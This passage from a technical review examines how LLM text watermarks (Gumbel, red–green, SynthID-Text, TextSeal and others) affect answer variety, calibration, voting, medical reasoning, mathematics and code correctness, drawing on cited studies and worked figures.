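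Answers to different prompts can also begin alike, because the window contains only tokens from the response, so every answer starts with the same random numbers. For the Gumbel watermark, *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit of (1 − TV)/(1 + TV) on the probability that the sampler picks the same token for two prompts, where TV is the total variation distance between their next-token distributions. When TV is 0.1, the limit is 82%.

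### Key collisions

A provider might try to avoid the problem by using a new key for every answer. The detector would then have to test each text against every key, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If one test has a false-alarm rate of p₀ and there are M keys, the overall rate is:

1 − (1 − p₀)^M

With 100 keys and a rate of 1% per key, the detector would flag 63% of unmarked texts.

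Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, conclude that providers can't avoid reusing keys. They call it a key collision when the sampler uses the same key and window twice. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token windows, but people reuse common phrases, and a repeated prompt brings back the same windows from the start.

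Wu and colleagues prove that under key collisions, a watermark can preserve the distribution of a set of answers only if it embeds no signal. By the agreement formula, preserving that distribution requires the variance of every q(a) to be zero, which leaves no signal to detect.

They also measured the effect by generating 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the absolute difference between the average scores of the watermarked and unwatermarked answers. In machine translation, scored by BLEU (word overlap with a reference translation), the difference was 5.64 points with the Gumbel watermark, compared with 0.77 points between two unwatermarked runs.

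Identical answers would produce this result without any loss of quality, even though it looks like serious damage. Averaging 100 independent answers gives a score ten times more precise than a single answer does, but averaging 100 copies of one answer adds no precision. With identical answers, the expected gap is therefore about 7.1 times the gap between two ordinary runs. The measured ratio is 7.3 for BLEU and ranges from 6.2 to 7.5 across the paper's five measures. When Wu and colleagues generated only one answer per prompt, they found no significant bias from the Gumbel watermark.

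With the Gumbel watermark, chance determined which prompts got a good translation all 100 times and which got a poor one all 100 times.

Wu and colleagues propose a watermark that leaves more real randomness in each draw. The sampler shuffles the vocabulary using the key and lays the token probabilities end to end in that order. It gives the first half of the total probability a weight of β and the second half a weight of 1 − β. At β = 0.5 the probabilities don't change, and at β = 0 the first half gets no weight. Raising β from 0 to 0.3 cut the BLEU gap from 1.24 to 0.86, close to the 0.77 for unwatermarked runs. In a separate text generation test, the same change cut the detection rate from 95% to 41% at a 1% false alarm rate.

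### How much variety different methods keep

Researchers usually measure variety with Self-BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words each answer shares with the other answers to the same prompt. A score of 1 (or 100, depending on the scale) means all the answers are identical.

Gloaguen and colleagues compared variety at matched detection rates, using 100 answers of 200 tokens to each of 100 questions. The Gumbel watermark and their own method with an average limit on perplexity had the best perplexity but also the highest Self-BLEU scores, meaning their answers were the most alike. The red–green watermark had worse perplexity but kept more variety, because it still draws at random from the altered probabilities.

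The Gumbel watermark is therefore better for someone who reads one answer, but someone who presses retry may prefer the red–green watermark.

Meta designed the two keys of *TextSeal* to restore variety to the Gumbel method. At each token the sampler uses the second key with probability α and the first key otherwise, and it makes this choice with real randomness. Two answers use the same key at a given token with probability:

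κ = (1 − α)² + α²

At the default α of 0.1, the chance that two answers use the same key at a given token, κ, is 82%. The chance that they do so for ten tokens in a row is 14%, and for twenty it is 2%. Once the answers diverge, their windows differ and they get unrelated random numbers, so long answers separate quickly even though most tokens use the first key.

The detector has no record of which key the sampler used for each token, so it adds up the scores under both keys, weighted by 1 − α and α. Scores under the wrong key are noise. With this simple detector, the amount of text needed for detection grows in proportion to 1/κ, where κ is the chance of sharing a key. That means 22% more text at α = 0.1 and twice as much at α = 0.5.

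Meta's researchers compared this design with SynthID-Text on 400-token answers from Qwen3.5-27B. They varied α from 0 to 0.5 and the number of tournament rounds from 2 to 20, and TextSeal was easier to detect at every level of variety. Part of its lead may come from its detector, which runs a second, smaller model to give uncertain tokens more weight. In another test, one version of randomly switching the watermark off for some tokens did slightly better than two keys at the highest detection levels. The researchers still chose the two-key design because it suits speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

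In December 2026, Mistral published a design with many more keys. Its Keyrings method draws one hidden set of keys, a keyring, for each request. In Mistral's tests, each keyring held up to eight keys, and the number of keyrings ranged from 1 to 64. The sampler can also mix private random noise into the keyed noise, which makes answers more varied but the watermark slightly harder to detect.

Mistral compared watermarks on 256-token outputs, at settings that raised Self-BLEU by about 3.3 points over unwatermarked text. With or without the private noise, Keyrings reached a detection rate of 91% to 95% at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, higher than SynthID-Text and TextSeal. Only part of this lead comes from the sampler, because Mistral also improved the detector, which catches more of TextSeal's output than TextSeal's own detector does.

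With 64 keyrings, any two requests have a 1.6% chance of sharing a keyring, but in a group of ten requests there is a 52% chance that at least two do. Detection again becomes harder. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.1%, a detector that tests 64 keys must limit the false-alarm rate of each test to about 0.0016%. If its scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold rises from 3.1 standard deviations to about 4.2, and a 90% detection rate then requires about 55% more text.

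### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Variety can also show uncertainty, because a model that gives five different answers to a factual question probably can't answer it reliably. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Confidence can mean the probabilities the network computes, a number the model writes in its answer, or the agreement among repeated answers, and a watermark affects each of these differently.

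The network computes token probabilities before the sampler applies any watermark, so the watermark doesn't change them if the provider reports them as computed. If the provider instead reported the probabilities after a Gumbel watermark, every chosen token would show 100%.

A stated confidence, such as "I am 80% sure", is part of the response, so a watermark that preserves the distribution of whole responses, averaged over keys, also preserves the relation between answers and stated confidence. A single key could still cause a systematic error. Suppose every answer ends with "My confidence is" and the model is equally likely to write 80% or 90% next. Those words fill the window every time, so a Gumbel sampler would choose the same number on every question. The average stated confidence would be five points too high or too low for as long as the provider kept the key.

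Agreement across samples is the measure of uncertainty most vulnerable to watermarking. Suppose a model gives answer A with 60% probability and answer B with 40%, and a program asks the same question ten times. With ordinary sampling, A comes up about six times, and the split indicates the model's uncertainty. All ten answers agree only 0.6% of the time.

If the sampler uses a Gumbel watermark with a fixed key, and all ten answers reach the choice with the same window of preceding tokens, all ten agree. The program gets ten As with 60% of keys and ten Bs with the other 40%. In both cases the vote is unanimous, as it would be if the model were certain.

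With a red–green watermark at δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, the probability of A rises from 60% to 92% if A is green and B is red, falls to 17% if only B is green, and stays at 60% if both have the same colour. The average across keys is 57%, so A becomes slightly less likely overall. For half of all keys, a program that estimated the model's confidence by counting answers could be wrong by 32 or 43 percentage points.

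| Sampling | One answer is A | All ten answers agree | A wins a vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 0.6% | 73% |
| Red–green, δ = 2, one key | 57% | 15% | 62% |
| Gumbel, one key | 60% | 100% | 60% |

The figures are averages over keys, and a coin toss settles tied votes. They show how reusing a key affects majority voting, a common way to get more accurate answers from a model. When answers are independent, voting helps because errors scatter while the model's most likely answer accumulates votes. If A is correct, a vote of ten raises accuracy from 60% to 73%, and a vote of 100 raises it to 98%. Under the Gumbel watermark with a reused key, accuracy stays at 60% regardless of the number of votes.

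The watermark helps when the model's most likely answer is wrong, because it stops voting from making that error more likely. But voting is worthwhile only where the most likely answer is usually right, so on the tasks where people use voting, the watermark should reduce accuracy overall.

Best-of-n selection, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the best, loses more from repeated answers. If each answer has a 10% chance of being good, ten independent answers include at least one good one 65% of the time, while ten identical answers do so only 10% of the time. Guo and colleagues note that Verma, Phan and Trivedi had to relax the Gumbel method for this reason when they used best-of-n selection to repair a watermarked model's alignment.

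### What happens to agreement in practice

Few studies directly measure calibration under watermarking. Guo and colleagues (November 2026) appear to be the only ones who have tested whether agreement between watermarked answers still reveals uncertainty. They left out red–green watermarks because those alter every response by design. No one seems to have run comparable tests of stated confidence.

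The tests used the Gumbel watermark that comes with vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. The open model Qwen2.5-7B answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The last column in the table measures how well agreement among the ten answers predicts correctness. It gives the chance that a question with a correct majority answer had a larger majority than a question with a wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 50% means that agreement does not help predict correctness.

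| Task | Watermark | All ten responses identical | Majority answer correct | Agreement predicts correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, short answer | None | 36% | 57.1% | 83% |
| Trivia, short answer | Gumbel | 99.9% | 54.7% | 50% |
| Trivia, with reasoning | None | 2% | 63.5% | 87% |
| Trivia, with reasoning | Gumbel | 88% | 59.4% | 52% |
| School mathematics | None | 0% | 92.8% | 89% |
| School mathematics | Gumbel | 8% | 90.7% | 82% |

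With the watermark, repeated answers to short trivia questions almost always agreed, so agreement no longer indicated how uncertain the model was. A program that accepted unanimous answers would have accepted nearly every answer, including the 45% that were wrong. The effect was smaller in mathematics because solutions are longer and have more room to diverge.

Yet diverging early doesn't always help. Models often introduce their final answer with a fixed phrase such as "The answer is". If that phrase is at least as long as the window, every response that uses it reaches the answer with the same window and gets the same random numbers. Guo and colleagues call these phrases template funnels. Requiring answers in JSON, a structured data format with fixed field names, creates the same problem. On mathematics in that format, the predictive value of agreement fell from 91% to 76%.

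Because of funnels, changing the prompt slightly each time does not solve the problem either. When Guo and colleagues added a random string to every prompt, 81% of requests for short trivia answers still returned ten identical responses. vLLM has a setting that leaves a token unmarked when its window overlaps the prompt. This setting fully restored variety in short trivia answers, but 91% of requests with JSON formatting still returned ten identical responses.

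Claude and Gemini use versions of SynthID-Text, so its results matter more to most readers. Guo and colleagues tested the two-candidate version with 30 rounds and a fixed key on five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. On trivia, majority-vote accuracy fell by 3.7 points on average, compared with 6.1 for the fixed-key Gumbel watermark. Without a watermark, a majority vote over ten answers improved accuracy by 5.5 points over a single answer, so the Gumbel watermark eliminated the benefit of voting and SynthID-Text removed about two-thirds of it.

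Semantic entropy measures uncertainty by grouping the ten answers to a question by meaning and calculating how widely they spread. Its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones fell by 9.2 points with SynthID-Text and 27.8 with the Gumbel watermark. The share of questions with at least one correct answer among the ten, which is the upper limit for best-of-n selection, fell across all tasks by 4.4 points with SynthID-Text and 8.2 with the Gumbel watermark, and by 21.9 in the Gumbel watermark's worst case.

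Whether Claude's users see anything similar depends on settings that Anthropic hasn't published. The experiments used a temperature of 1 without top-p or top-k limits. At lower temperatures, a model's answers vary less even without a watermark, so a watermark has less variety to remove.

### The price of independent answers

Guo and colleagues give a formula for how far each remedy helps at a template funnel. If κ is the probability that two answers use the same random numbers, then:

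chance that two answers agree = Σ p(a)² + κ · (1 − Σ p(a)²)

Reusing random numbers also makes the vote count less reliable, because it multiplies the count's variance for K answers by 1 + (K − 1) · κ. Dividing K by that factor gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. The table applies both formulas to ten answers from the model that favours A by 60% to 40%.

| How the sampler chooses keys | κ | Two answers agree | Ten answers are worth |
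|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed key | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Two keys, α = 0.1 | 82% | 91% | 1.2 |
| Two keys, α = 0.5 | 50% | 76% | 1.8 |
| 16 keys, one at random per answer | 6.3% | 55% | 6.4 |
| 64 keys, one at random per answer | 1.6% | 53% | 8.8 |
| A different key for each answer | 0% | 52% | 10 |

Using two keys works well for long prose but helps little when the whole answer depends on one token after a fixed phrase. On short trivia answers, vLLM's version of the two-key method raised the predictive value of agreement from 50% to 69% at α = 0.1 and to 76% at α = 0.5, compared with 83% without a watermark. On mathematics in plain format, the predictive value reached 87% and 89%, about the same as without a watermark.

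Making repeated answers fully independent makes the watermark clearly harder to detect. With a fixed key, the detector identified 51.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's JSON mathematics answers at a 1% false alarm rate. Giving each of the ten answers its own key reduced this to 33.1%, because the detector had to test ten keys. Keeping one key but masking every window that another answer had already used reduced it to 28.6%, because only 53% of the tokens were still watermarked.

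Guo and colleagues' own method, SOLO, also masks windows across the ten answers, but each window combines the last two tokens with one token from each of two stretches further back. Two answers therefore share a window only if those earlier tokens also match. This raises the share of tokens that are marked to 68% and the detection rate to 37.1%. On all five models, agreement among the answers was as informative as it was without a watermark, but the detector still identified far fewer answers than with a fixed key.

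SOLO's guarantee covers only answers that a program asks for in a single request. Separate requests still share the provider's key, so the guarantee wouldn't protect thirty students who ask the same essay question, or someone who presses retry. A writer who wants alternatives may do better to ask for ten suggestions in one response, because a watermark that preserves whole responses also preserves the variety within them. Those suggestions can't replace a vote among separate answers, however, because the model sees its earlier suggestions as it writes the later ones.

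## Whether reasoning and mathematics suffer

A watermark that does no visible harm to ordinary prose could still damage reasoning, because later steps in a calculation or a diagnosis build on earlier ones, and one wrong word can lead to a wrong conclusion. In a letter or a review, a badly chosen word usually affects only its own sentence.

### How one token can redirect a chain of steps

The network predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens the sampler has already picked. If a model adding up a bill writes "42" where the right number is "48", the rest of the sum will probably use 42.

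The risk grows with the number of steps. Suppose a solution contains 50 tokens where a wrong choice would spoil it. If each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, all 50 are right 95% of the time. If the chance of error at each token rises to 0.5%, that figure falls to 78%, and at 3% it falls to 22%.

Some watermarks can cause changes of this size. Suppose the model is choosing between only two tokens, the right one with a probability of 99.9% and a wrong one with 0.1%. Averaged over keys, a red–green watermark with δ = 3 and half the vocabulary green raises the wrong token's probability to 0.5%. SynthID-Text with 30 rounds and five candidates per match raises it to about 3%. The Gumbel watermark and the two-candidate version of SynthID-Text leave it at 0.1%.

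An error does less harm in real solutions than in this example, because models often correct it a few lines later. They can also reach the right answer despite the error, so a test that checks only final answers can miss the damage. In an example from Rieff and colleagues, a boy falls ill after taking an antibiotic, and the correct option is an enzyme deficiency in the red blood cells. One response diagnoses a defect of the cell membrane, which is a different disease, but still picks the enzyme option. It gets full marks, though its explanation would mislead a doctor.

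### Five watermarks on medical questions

In 2026, Rieff and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, ran the most detailed study of this problem. They tested five watermarks: red–green, Gumbel, SynthID-Text, the perplexity-limited method from the optimisation framework described earlier, and DipMark. DipMark is a distribution-preserving method that shuffles the vocabulary with the key and samples only from the second half of the total probability.

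Eleven language models answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exams. Seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answered 2,000 harder questions about X-rays, tissue samples and other medical images. All the models were open, had 4 to 70 billion parameters, and had to explain their reasoning before choosing an option.

Watermarking would have seemed safe if judged by accuracy alone, which stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the unmarked model for most models and methods, even at high detection rates. The clearest exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B and two 70-billion-parameter models specialised in medicine.

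The researchers then examined the explanations, aiming for 99% watermark detection with each model and method. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each answer without telling it whether the answer was watermarked or which option was right. It flagged invented terms, real terms used wrongly, misspellings, contradictions and details that didn't match the patient in the question.

A board-certified physician checked the judge by annotating 500 single answers and 150 pairs without knowing which model or watermark had produced them. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), their agreement was 0.75 for invented terms and 0.76 for confident errors (fluent arguments built on a false premise). It was only 0.42 for misused terms, so the counts of those are less reliable.

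The table shows the results for Phi-4-14B, an open model from Microsoft and one of the most affected. The second column gives the share of answers with the right option but at least one flagged fault.

| Watermark | Right option, faulty reasoning | Invented terms per 100 answers | Misspelled terms per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| DipMark | 15.0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel, distortionary version | 17.9% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
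| Red–green, δ = 3 | 20.9% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Perplexity-limited | 21.0% | 4.1 | 69.7 |
| SynthID-Text, five candidates | 26.3% | 6.9 | 10.7 |

With SynthID-Text, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning more than doubled, while accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. On OpenBioLLM-70B, one of the medical models, that share rose from 12.9% to 27.5%, but accuracy fell more, by 11.4 points.

The invented terms included "Naftifloxacin", an antibiotic that doesn't exist, and "plutonium channels" for potassium channels. Such obvious nonsense may do less harm than a fluent sentence with one wrong word, which a spell-checker would not catch. One watermarked answer stated that benzodiazepines increase the duration for which certain channels in nerve cells stay open. They increase the frequency of opening, while barbiturates increase the duration.

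The worst counts came from small medical models. SynthID-Text raised the number of invented terms per 100 answers from 1.5 to 40.7 for Lingshu-7B, a vision-language model. MedGemma-4B gained 12.6 invented and 24.3 misused terms per 100 answers, but its share of right answers with faulty reasoning rose by only 0.4 points. This share had little room to rise because the model chose the right option only 24% of the time and most of its right answers already contained a fault.

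The medical vision-language models also described images less accurately with a watermark. Without one, Lingshu-7B made 0.77 claims per question that the image contradicted. With SynthID-Text, it made 1.05, and the number of claims the image supported fell from 1.15 to 1.01. The larger general-purpose models showed no significant change.

Rieff and colleagues report that when the watermarked and unwatermarked answers to a question were both right, up to 40% of the pairs relied on contradictory diagnostic claims. They had no pairs of unwatermarked answers for comparison, so this figure includes ordinary variation between answers. On MedGemma-4B, the share was about the same with DipMark (35%) as with SynthID-Text (36%), even though DipMark barely changed the number of invented terms. The watermark may therefore not have caused most of these contradictions.

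### What happens at a turning point in the argument

Rieff and colleagues think most of the damage arises where a model commits to one interpretation of the evidence. To test this, they wrote the opening words of an answer and had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, continue with or without a watermark. Some openings pointed towards the right answer and others towards a wrong one. They used three questions and ran 200 pairs of trials for each combination of question, opening and watermark, with varying keys.

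One question concerned a boy with swelling and blood in his urine two weeks after a rash, a history typical of kidney inflammation after a streptococcal infection. The misleading opening described tissue damage typical of another kidney disease. Without a watermark, the opening lowered accuracy only from 64.0% to 60.7%, because the model usually returned to the boy's history and rejected the wrong diagnosis. With the perplexity-limited watermark, accuracy was 43.5%.

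On another question, a helpful opening raised accuracy from 35.3% to 53.3%. With the same opening, a red–green watermark at δ = 3 lowered accuracy to 38.0%, removing most of the benefit, and the perplexity-limited watermark lowered it to 39.0%.

These losses are large, and because the keys varied, it is unlikely that one unlucky key caused them. But the published comparison doesn't include a watermarked run with no opening, so the watermark may have made the model worse at these three questions regardless of what the opening said.

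The effect is also too large for one altered token to explain. On the remaining question, accuracy with a misleading opening fell from 30.7% to 14.5% under a red–green watermark at δ = 1. If the outcome depended on a single choice between a right and a wrong interpretation, and the right one had a 30.7% chance, a watermark of that strength would raise that chance slightly, to about 32.5% averaged over keys. The loss must build up over many choices later in the answer, or come from something else in the set-up.

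All the watermarks in this experiment were distortionary. With a distribution-preserving one, gains and losses should cancel over many keys.

### How far the medical results transfer

The 26.3% figure for SynthID-Text comes from a distortionary version with five candidates per match, not the two-candidate version that Google tested on Gemini users. Rieff and colleagues ran several versions on Phi-4-14B, and their results show which settings start to cause damage. The table reports accuracy over all 2,000 questions, but its last column counts confident errors only among answers that chose the right option.

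| Candidates per match | Detection rate | Accuracy | Right answers with a confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 81.5% | about 12% |
| 2 | 48% | 81.2% | about 14% |
| 3 | 85% | 80.8% | about 14% |
| 4 | 97% | 80.0% | 19% |
| 5 | 99% | 79.3% | 25% |

The quality of the explanations stayed close to the unmarked model's up to a detection rate of about 90%, then dropped sharply. With the red–green watermark, by contrast, confident errors rose steadily from 14.2% at the weakest setting to 21.6% at the strongest, so a provider could trade detection for quality in small steps.

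With two candidates, accuracy on the licensing questions rose by an average of 0.2 points across the six models without a separate reasoning trace and fell by an average of 0.6 points across the seven vision-language models. Either change could easily be due to chance.

On most of these models, the two-candidate version can't reach 99% detection for answers of a few hundred words. On Llama 3.1 70B, it caught only 38% of answers. A provider that wants 99% would have to find a better detector or use a distortionary setting, or else accept lower detection on short answers. The medical results are a strong argument against the distortionary setting, at least for small models.

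DipMark did the least damage, as its guarantee predicts, but it was also harder to detect. Its detector caught only 60% of Phi-4-14B's watermarked answers, so these results don't show that DipMark would do less damage than the other methods at the same detection rate.

DipMark also had some effect. On the licensing questions, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning rose on all six models, by 1.7 points on average, and the 3.6-point rise on Phi-4-14B was statistically significant. On the vision-language models, the average change was only 0.1 points. Rieff and colleagues used a single fixed key, which can favour the same poor word whenever a stock phrase such as "the most likely diagnosis is" comes up. They had no seed control, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to chance.

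Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.6 points with DipMark in the main accuracy results, but 1.6 in the closer audit of the explanations. DipMark had only one setting, so a difference in strength can't explain the gap. With SynthID-Text, the same model lost 24.4 points in the main results and 2.0 in the audit. The main pattern doesn't depend on these numbers, but the inconsistencies make the size of the accuracy losses uncertain.

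Watermarking harmed reasoning least in the larger general-purpose models. On Llama 3.1 70B, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning was 8.1% without a watermark and rose by less than two points with every method except the perplexity-limited one, which raised it by 7.5 points. On Gemma 4 31B, a vision-language model, the share barely changed with four of the five methods. The two medical models with 70 billion parameters did much worse, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Their specialised training may have made their word predictions less certain, but the study doesn't test that.

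Rieff and colleagues acknowledge that the largest commercial models may behave differently. They also note that multiple-choice questions don't cover conversations or medical reports, where each watermarked answer becomes part of the input for the next.

### Marking the trace or only the answer

A reasoning model writes a long reasoning trace before its final answer, and users often see only the answer. A provider can therefore watermark both or only the answer. Rieff and colleagues compared the two options by testing four open reasoning models on the licensing questions, using the red–green watermark with δ at 1, 3 and 5. The table gives accuracy at the strongest setting.

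| Model | No watermark | Answer only | Trace and answer | Extra length with trace marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.2% | 58.9% | 57.2% | +69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 82.1% | +56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 92.3% | 90.8% | 89.8% | +45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 94.6% | 94.1% | 77.1% | +36% |

Watermarking the reasoning trace made the models repeatedly revisit the same points. In one example, the unwatermarked model drew a conclusion from a patient's normal calcium level, while the watermarked model kept rechecking the level. The judge rated the watermarked traces as much less efficient and less precise in their terminology, though the final answer still followed from the reasoning.

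The strength of the bonus may explain the loops. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of moving on to the next step and a 2% chance of writing "Wait" and starting a check. At δ = 5, the probability of "Wait" rises to 75% if it is green and the other continuation is red. The same short phrase can set off the same check each time it recurs.

Qwen3.5-27B lost only 0.6 points at δ = 3 but 17.5 points at δ = 5. It already wrote the longest traces, and the researchers capped every output at 10,000 tokens, so some of the loss may have come from traces that hit the limit before giving an answer.

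When only the answer carried the watermark, outputs stayed about as long as before, and the judge found no difference from unmarked answers on any of its measures of reasoning. At δ = 5, accuracy fell in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.1 points, though no single drop was clearly larger than chance would produce. At δ = 3, no model lost more than 0.7 points. Rieff and colleagues call answer-only marking "essentially free", which is fair for moderate strengths.

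Leaving the trace unmarked also reduces detection only slightly when the watermark is strong. The researchers ran the detector on the final answers alone. At δ = 5, it caught between 92% and 99% of them when only the answer was marked, and at least 98.9% when the trace was marked too. The gap was wider at δ = 3 on the 70-billion-parameter model, where the detector caught 59% with answer-only marking and 82% with both marked. Rieff and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of marking both to longer output, which gives the detector more tokens to count.

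The experiment tested only the red–green watermark. A distribution-preserving method should damage a trace much less, since it doesn't make words like "Wait" more common on average. But traces often repeat themselves, so the sampler would need to mask repeated contexts, and no one seems to have measured how well this works on medical questions.

### Contest problems and school mathematics

*Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasonMark, a watermark designed for reasoning models. ReasonMark leaves the reasoning trace unmarked and uses the trace to set how strongly it marks each word of the answer.

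Once the trace is complete, the software identifies its most important tokens. These had high probabilities where the model's predictions changed sharply, and stayed among the likely candidates afterwards. The software then uses principal component analysis to reduce their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meanings, to the single direction in which they vary most.

As the model writes the answer, a green token a gets a bonus that depends on s(a), the similarity between its embedding and that direction:

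bonus(a) = 1.5 + 3 · s(a)

A green token with no relation to the trace gets a bonus of 1.5, and one with a similarity of 0.5 gets 3. The direction shifts gradually as the answer proceeds. The detector counts green tokens as usual and doesn't need the trace.

Liu and colleagues compared ReasonMark with twelve other watermarks on two 32-billion-parameter models. They used school math problems from GSM8K and problems from AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-32B. The last column gives the chance that a watermarked AIME solution scores higher on the detector than an unwatermarked text.

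| Watermark | AIME | GSM8K | Detection on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 94.0% | – |
| ReasonMark | 69.9% | 94.0% | 99.95% |
| EWD | 69.5% | 93.7% | 99.91% |
| Red–green, δ = 2 | 69.2% | 93.0% | 98.16% |
| Unbiased | 65.5% | 92.2% | 85.73% |
| Unigram | 56.0% | 93.9% | 93.27% |
| SynthID-Text | 52.3% | 90.5% | 83.12% |

The other seven methods scored between 63.0% and 69.2% on AIME and between 92.5% and 93.8% on GSM8K. Results on the second model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, followed the same pattern.

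ReasonMark performed best, but the comparison doesn't show why, because ReasonMark differed from conventional methods in two ways. It left the reasoning trace unmarked, whereas Liu and colleagues describe conventional methods as marking the entire output. It also adjusted the bonus to the meaning of each word. A basic red–green watermark on the answer alone might have done just as well, but the comparison didn't include one.

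The lead is also small. The 0.67-point accuracy gain in the paper's abstract matches the lead over the basic red–green watermark on AIME with the DeepSeek model. The lead over EWD, the best of the twelve on that test, is only 0.3 points. With 1,000 problems and a score of 70%, the standard error of a single run is about 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues averaged several runs, which reduces the error, but they don't report the number of runs or any error bars.

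The other methods' scores give a rough idea of the noise. EWD adds the same kind of bonus as the basic red–green watermark and changes how the detector weighs tokens, so the two should solve the same number of problems. Their scores differ by 0.3 points on AIME and 0.7 on GSM8K. SWEET marks only high-entropy tokens, so it should do less harm than the basic watermark, which marks every token, yet it scored 3.2 points lower on AIME. Differences in settings may have contributed to these gaps, but a gap of less than a point shouldn't decide which method is best.

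The drop for SynthID-Text, almost 18 points on AIME and 3.5 on GSM8K, is far too large to be noise of this kind. The bigger loss on AIME, the harder test, would fit damage that builds up step by step, since longer solutions offer more chances to go wrong. But the two-candidate version of SynthID-Text should lose nothing on average over keys, and the paper doesn't report the number of candidates, the number of keys or whether repeated contexts were masked.

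Here SynthID-Text had both the lowest accuracy and the lowest detection score of all the methods. A version with many candidates per match would normally damage the text but make the watermark easier to detect, as it did on the medical questions. The low detection score therefore suggests a problem with the software or with repeated contexts more than a deliberate choice of strength. Unbiased, another method designed to preserve the distribution, lost 4.5 points on AIME, which also needs an explanation.

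Other evidence on distribution-preserving watermarks in mathematics is more reassuring. In the test by Kim and colleagues, two such methods barely changed how many school problems a model solved. But school problems involve few word choices that a watermark could affect. Contest problems leave more room for harm, and the figures from Liu and colleagues are almost the only evidence on them.

The Unigram watermark lowered scores by 14 points on AIME but by almost nothing on GSM8K. It uses one fixed green list for every position in every text, so a digit or common symbol that happens to be red is less likely to be chosen throughout the solution. A red–green watermark that draws a new list at each step spreads its errors more evenly.

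ReasonMark needs access to the trace, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may work less well when the trace is very short or contains false statements.

### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes, often several at a time and in any order. Ordinary watermarks don't fit this process because the sampler has to compute a seed from the preceding tokens, some of which may still be blank.

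*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) adapts the red–green watermark to diffusion models. When a neighbouring token is still blank, the sampler averages the bonus over the tokens that might fill it. It also favours tokens that would put the likely choices for neighbouring positions on the green list.

On open-ended prompts, the detector caught 99% of watermarked answers averaging 275 tokens for LLaDA-8B and 213 for Dream-7B. Separate tests measured accuracy on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, programming and mathematics (GSM8K). LLaDA-8B averaged 59.4% without a watermark and between 53.7% and 56.0% with one, depending on which neighbouring tokens determined the seed. Dream-7B fell from 50.4% to between 47.0% and 50.1%.

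A simpler approach, which marks a token only when all the tokens needed for its seed are already in place, did much worse on Dream-7B. The model's accuracy fell to between 33% and 36%, and the detector caught at most 74% of its open-ended answers. On LLaDA-8B, the simpler approach reduced accuracy less than the new method did in two of the three configurations, but its watermark was again harder to detect.

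The losses come from a strong bonus, with δ at 4 or 5, so they are weak evidence about distribution-preserving watermarks. *DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) marks the meaning of short passages instead of single tokens. It tries several ways to fill some of the blanks, temporarily completes the passage each time, and keeps the version whose meaning best matches the key. The watermark survives paraphrasing much better than earlier ones, but generation takes 0.642 seconds per token instead of 0.054, about twelve times as long.

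## Whether code and other exact text suffers

A reader can often understand a medical explanation despite a badly chosen word, but a program that has "<" where it needs "<=", or calls a function that doesn't exist, crashes or returns wrong results. Small errors can also break data files with a fixed format and the commands that AI agents send to other software.

Code is the best-studied kind of exact text because software can check it. A benchmark runs each generated program against a set of tests and reports the pass rate, the share of programs that pass every test. Most of the studies below use HumanEval, with 164 Python problems, or MBPP, with 974 entry-level ones.

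### Little room for a mark or for a mistake

Exact text is hard to watermark for two reasons. At most positions the model gives one token nearly all the probability, so the key can seldom affect which token is chosen. And if the watermark does force a different token, that token is more likely to be an error than a synonym.

Suppose a program has 200 tokens, and at each one the model gives the only right token a probability of 99.9% and a single wrong token 0.1%. Assume that any wrong token ruins the program and that errors at different tokens are independent. Also assume that no window of preceding tokens repeats, so the key supplies independent random numbers each time. Without a watermark, the program is right with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

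With a red–green watermark at δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, both tokens are on the same list half the time, and the chance of an error stays at 0.1%. A quarter of the time only the right token is green, and the chance of an error falls to about 0.01%. In the remaining quarter only the wrong token is green, and the chance of an error rises to 0.73%. The average is 0.24%, so the program comes out right 62% of the time. A two-candidate tournament keeps the average at 0.1%, so the program still comes out right 82% of the time.

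| Watermark | Average error per token | Program comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 82% |
| Red–green, δ = 1 | 0.13% | 78% |
| Red–green, δ = 2 | 0.24% | 62% |
| Red–green, δ = 3 | 0.54% | 34% |
| Tournament, two candidates per match | 0.10% | 82% |
| Tournament, five candidates per match, 30 rounds | about 3% | below 1% |

Despite this damage, the red–green watermark makes the text almost no easier to detect. At δ = 2, the 200 tokens contain on average 0.36 more green tokens than expected by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. This gives a z-score of 0.05, while a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate needs about 2.3.

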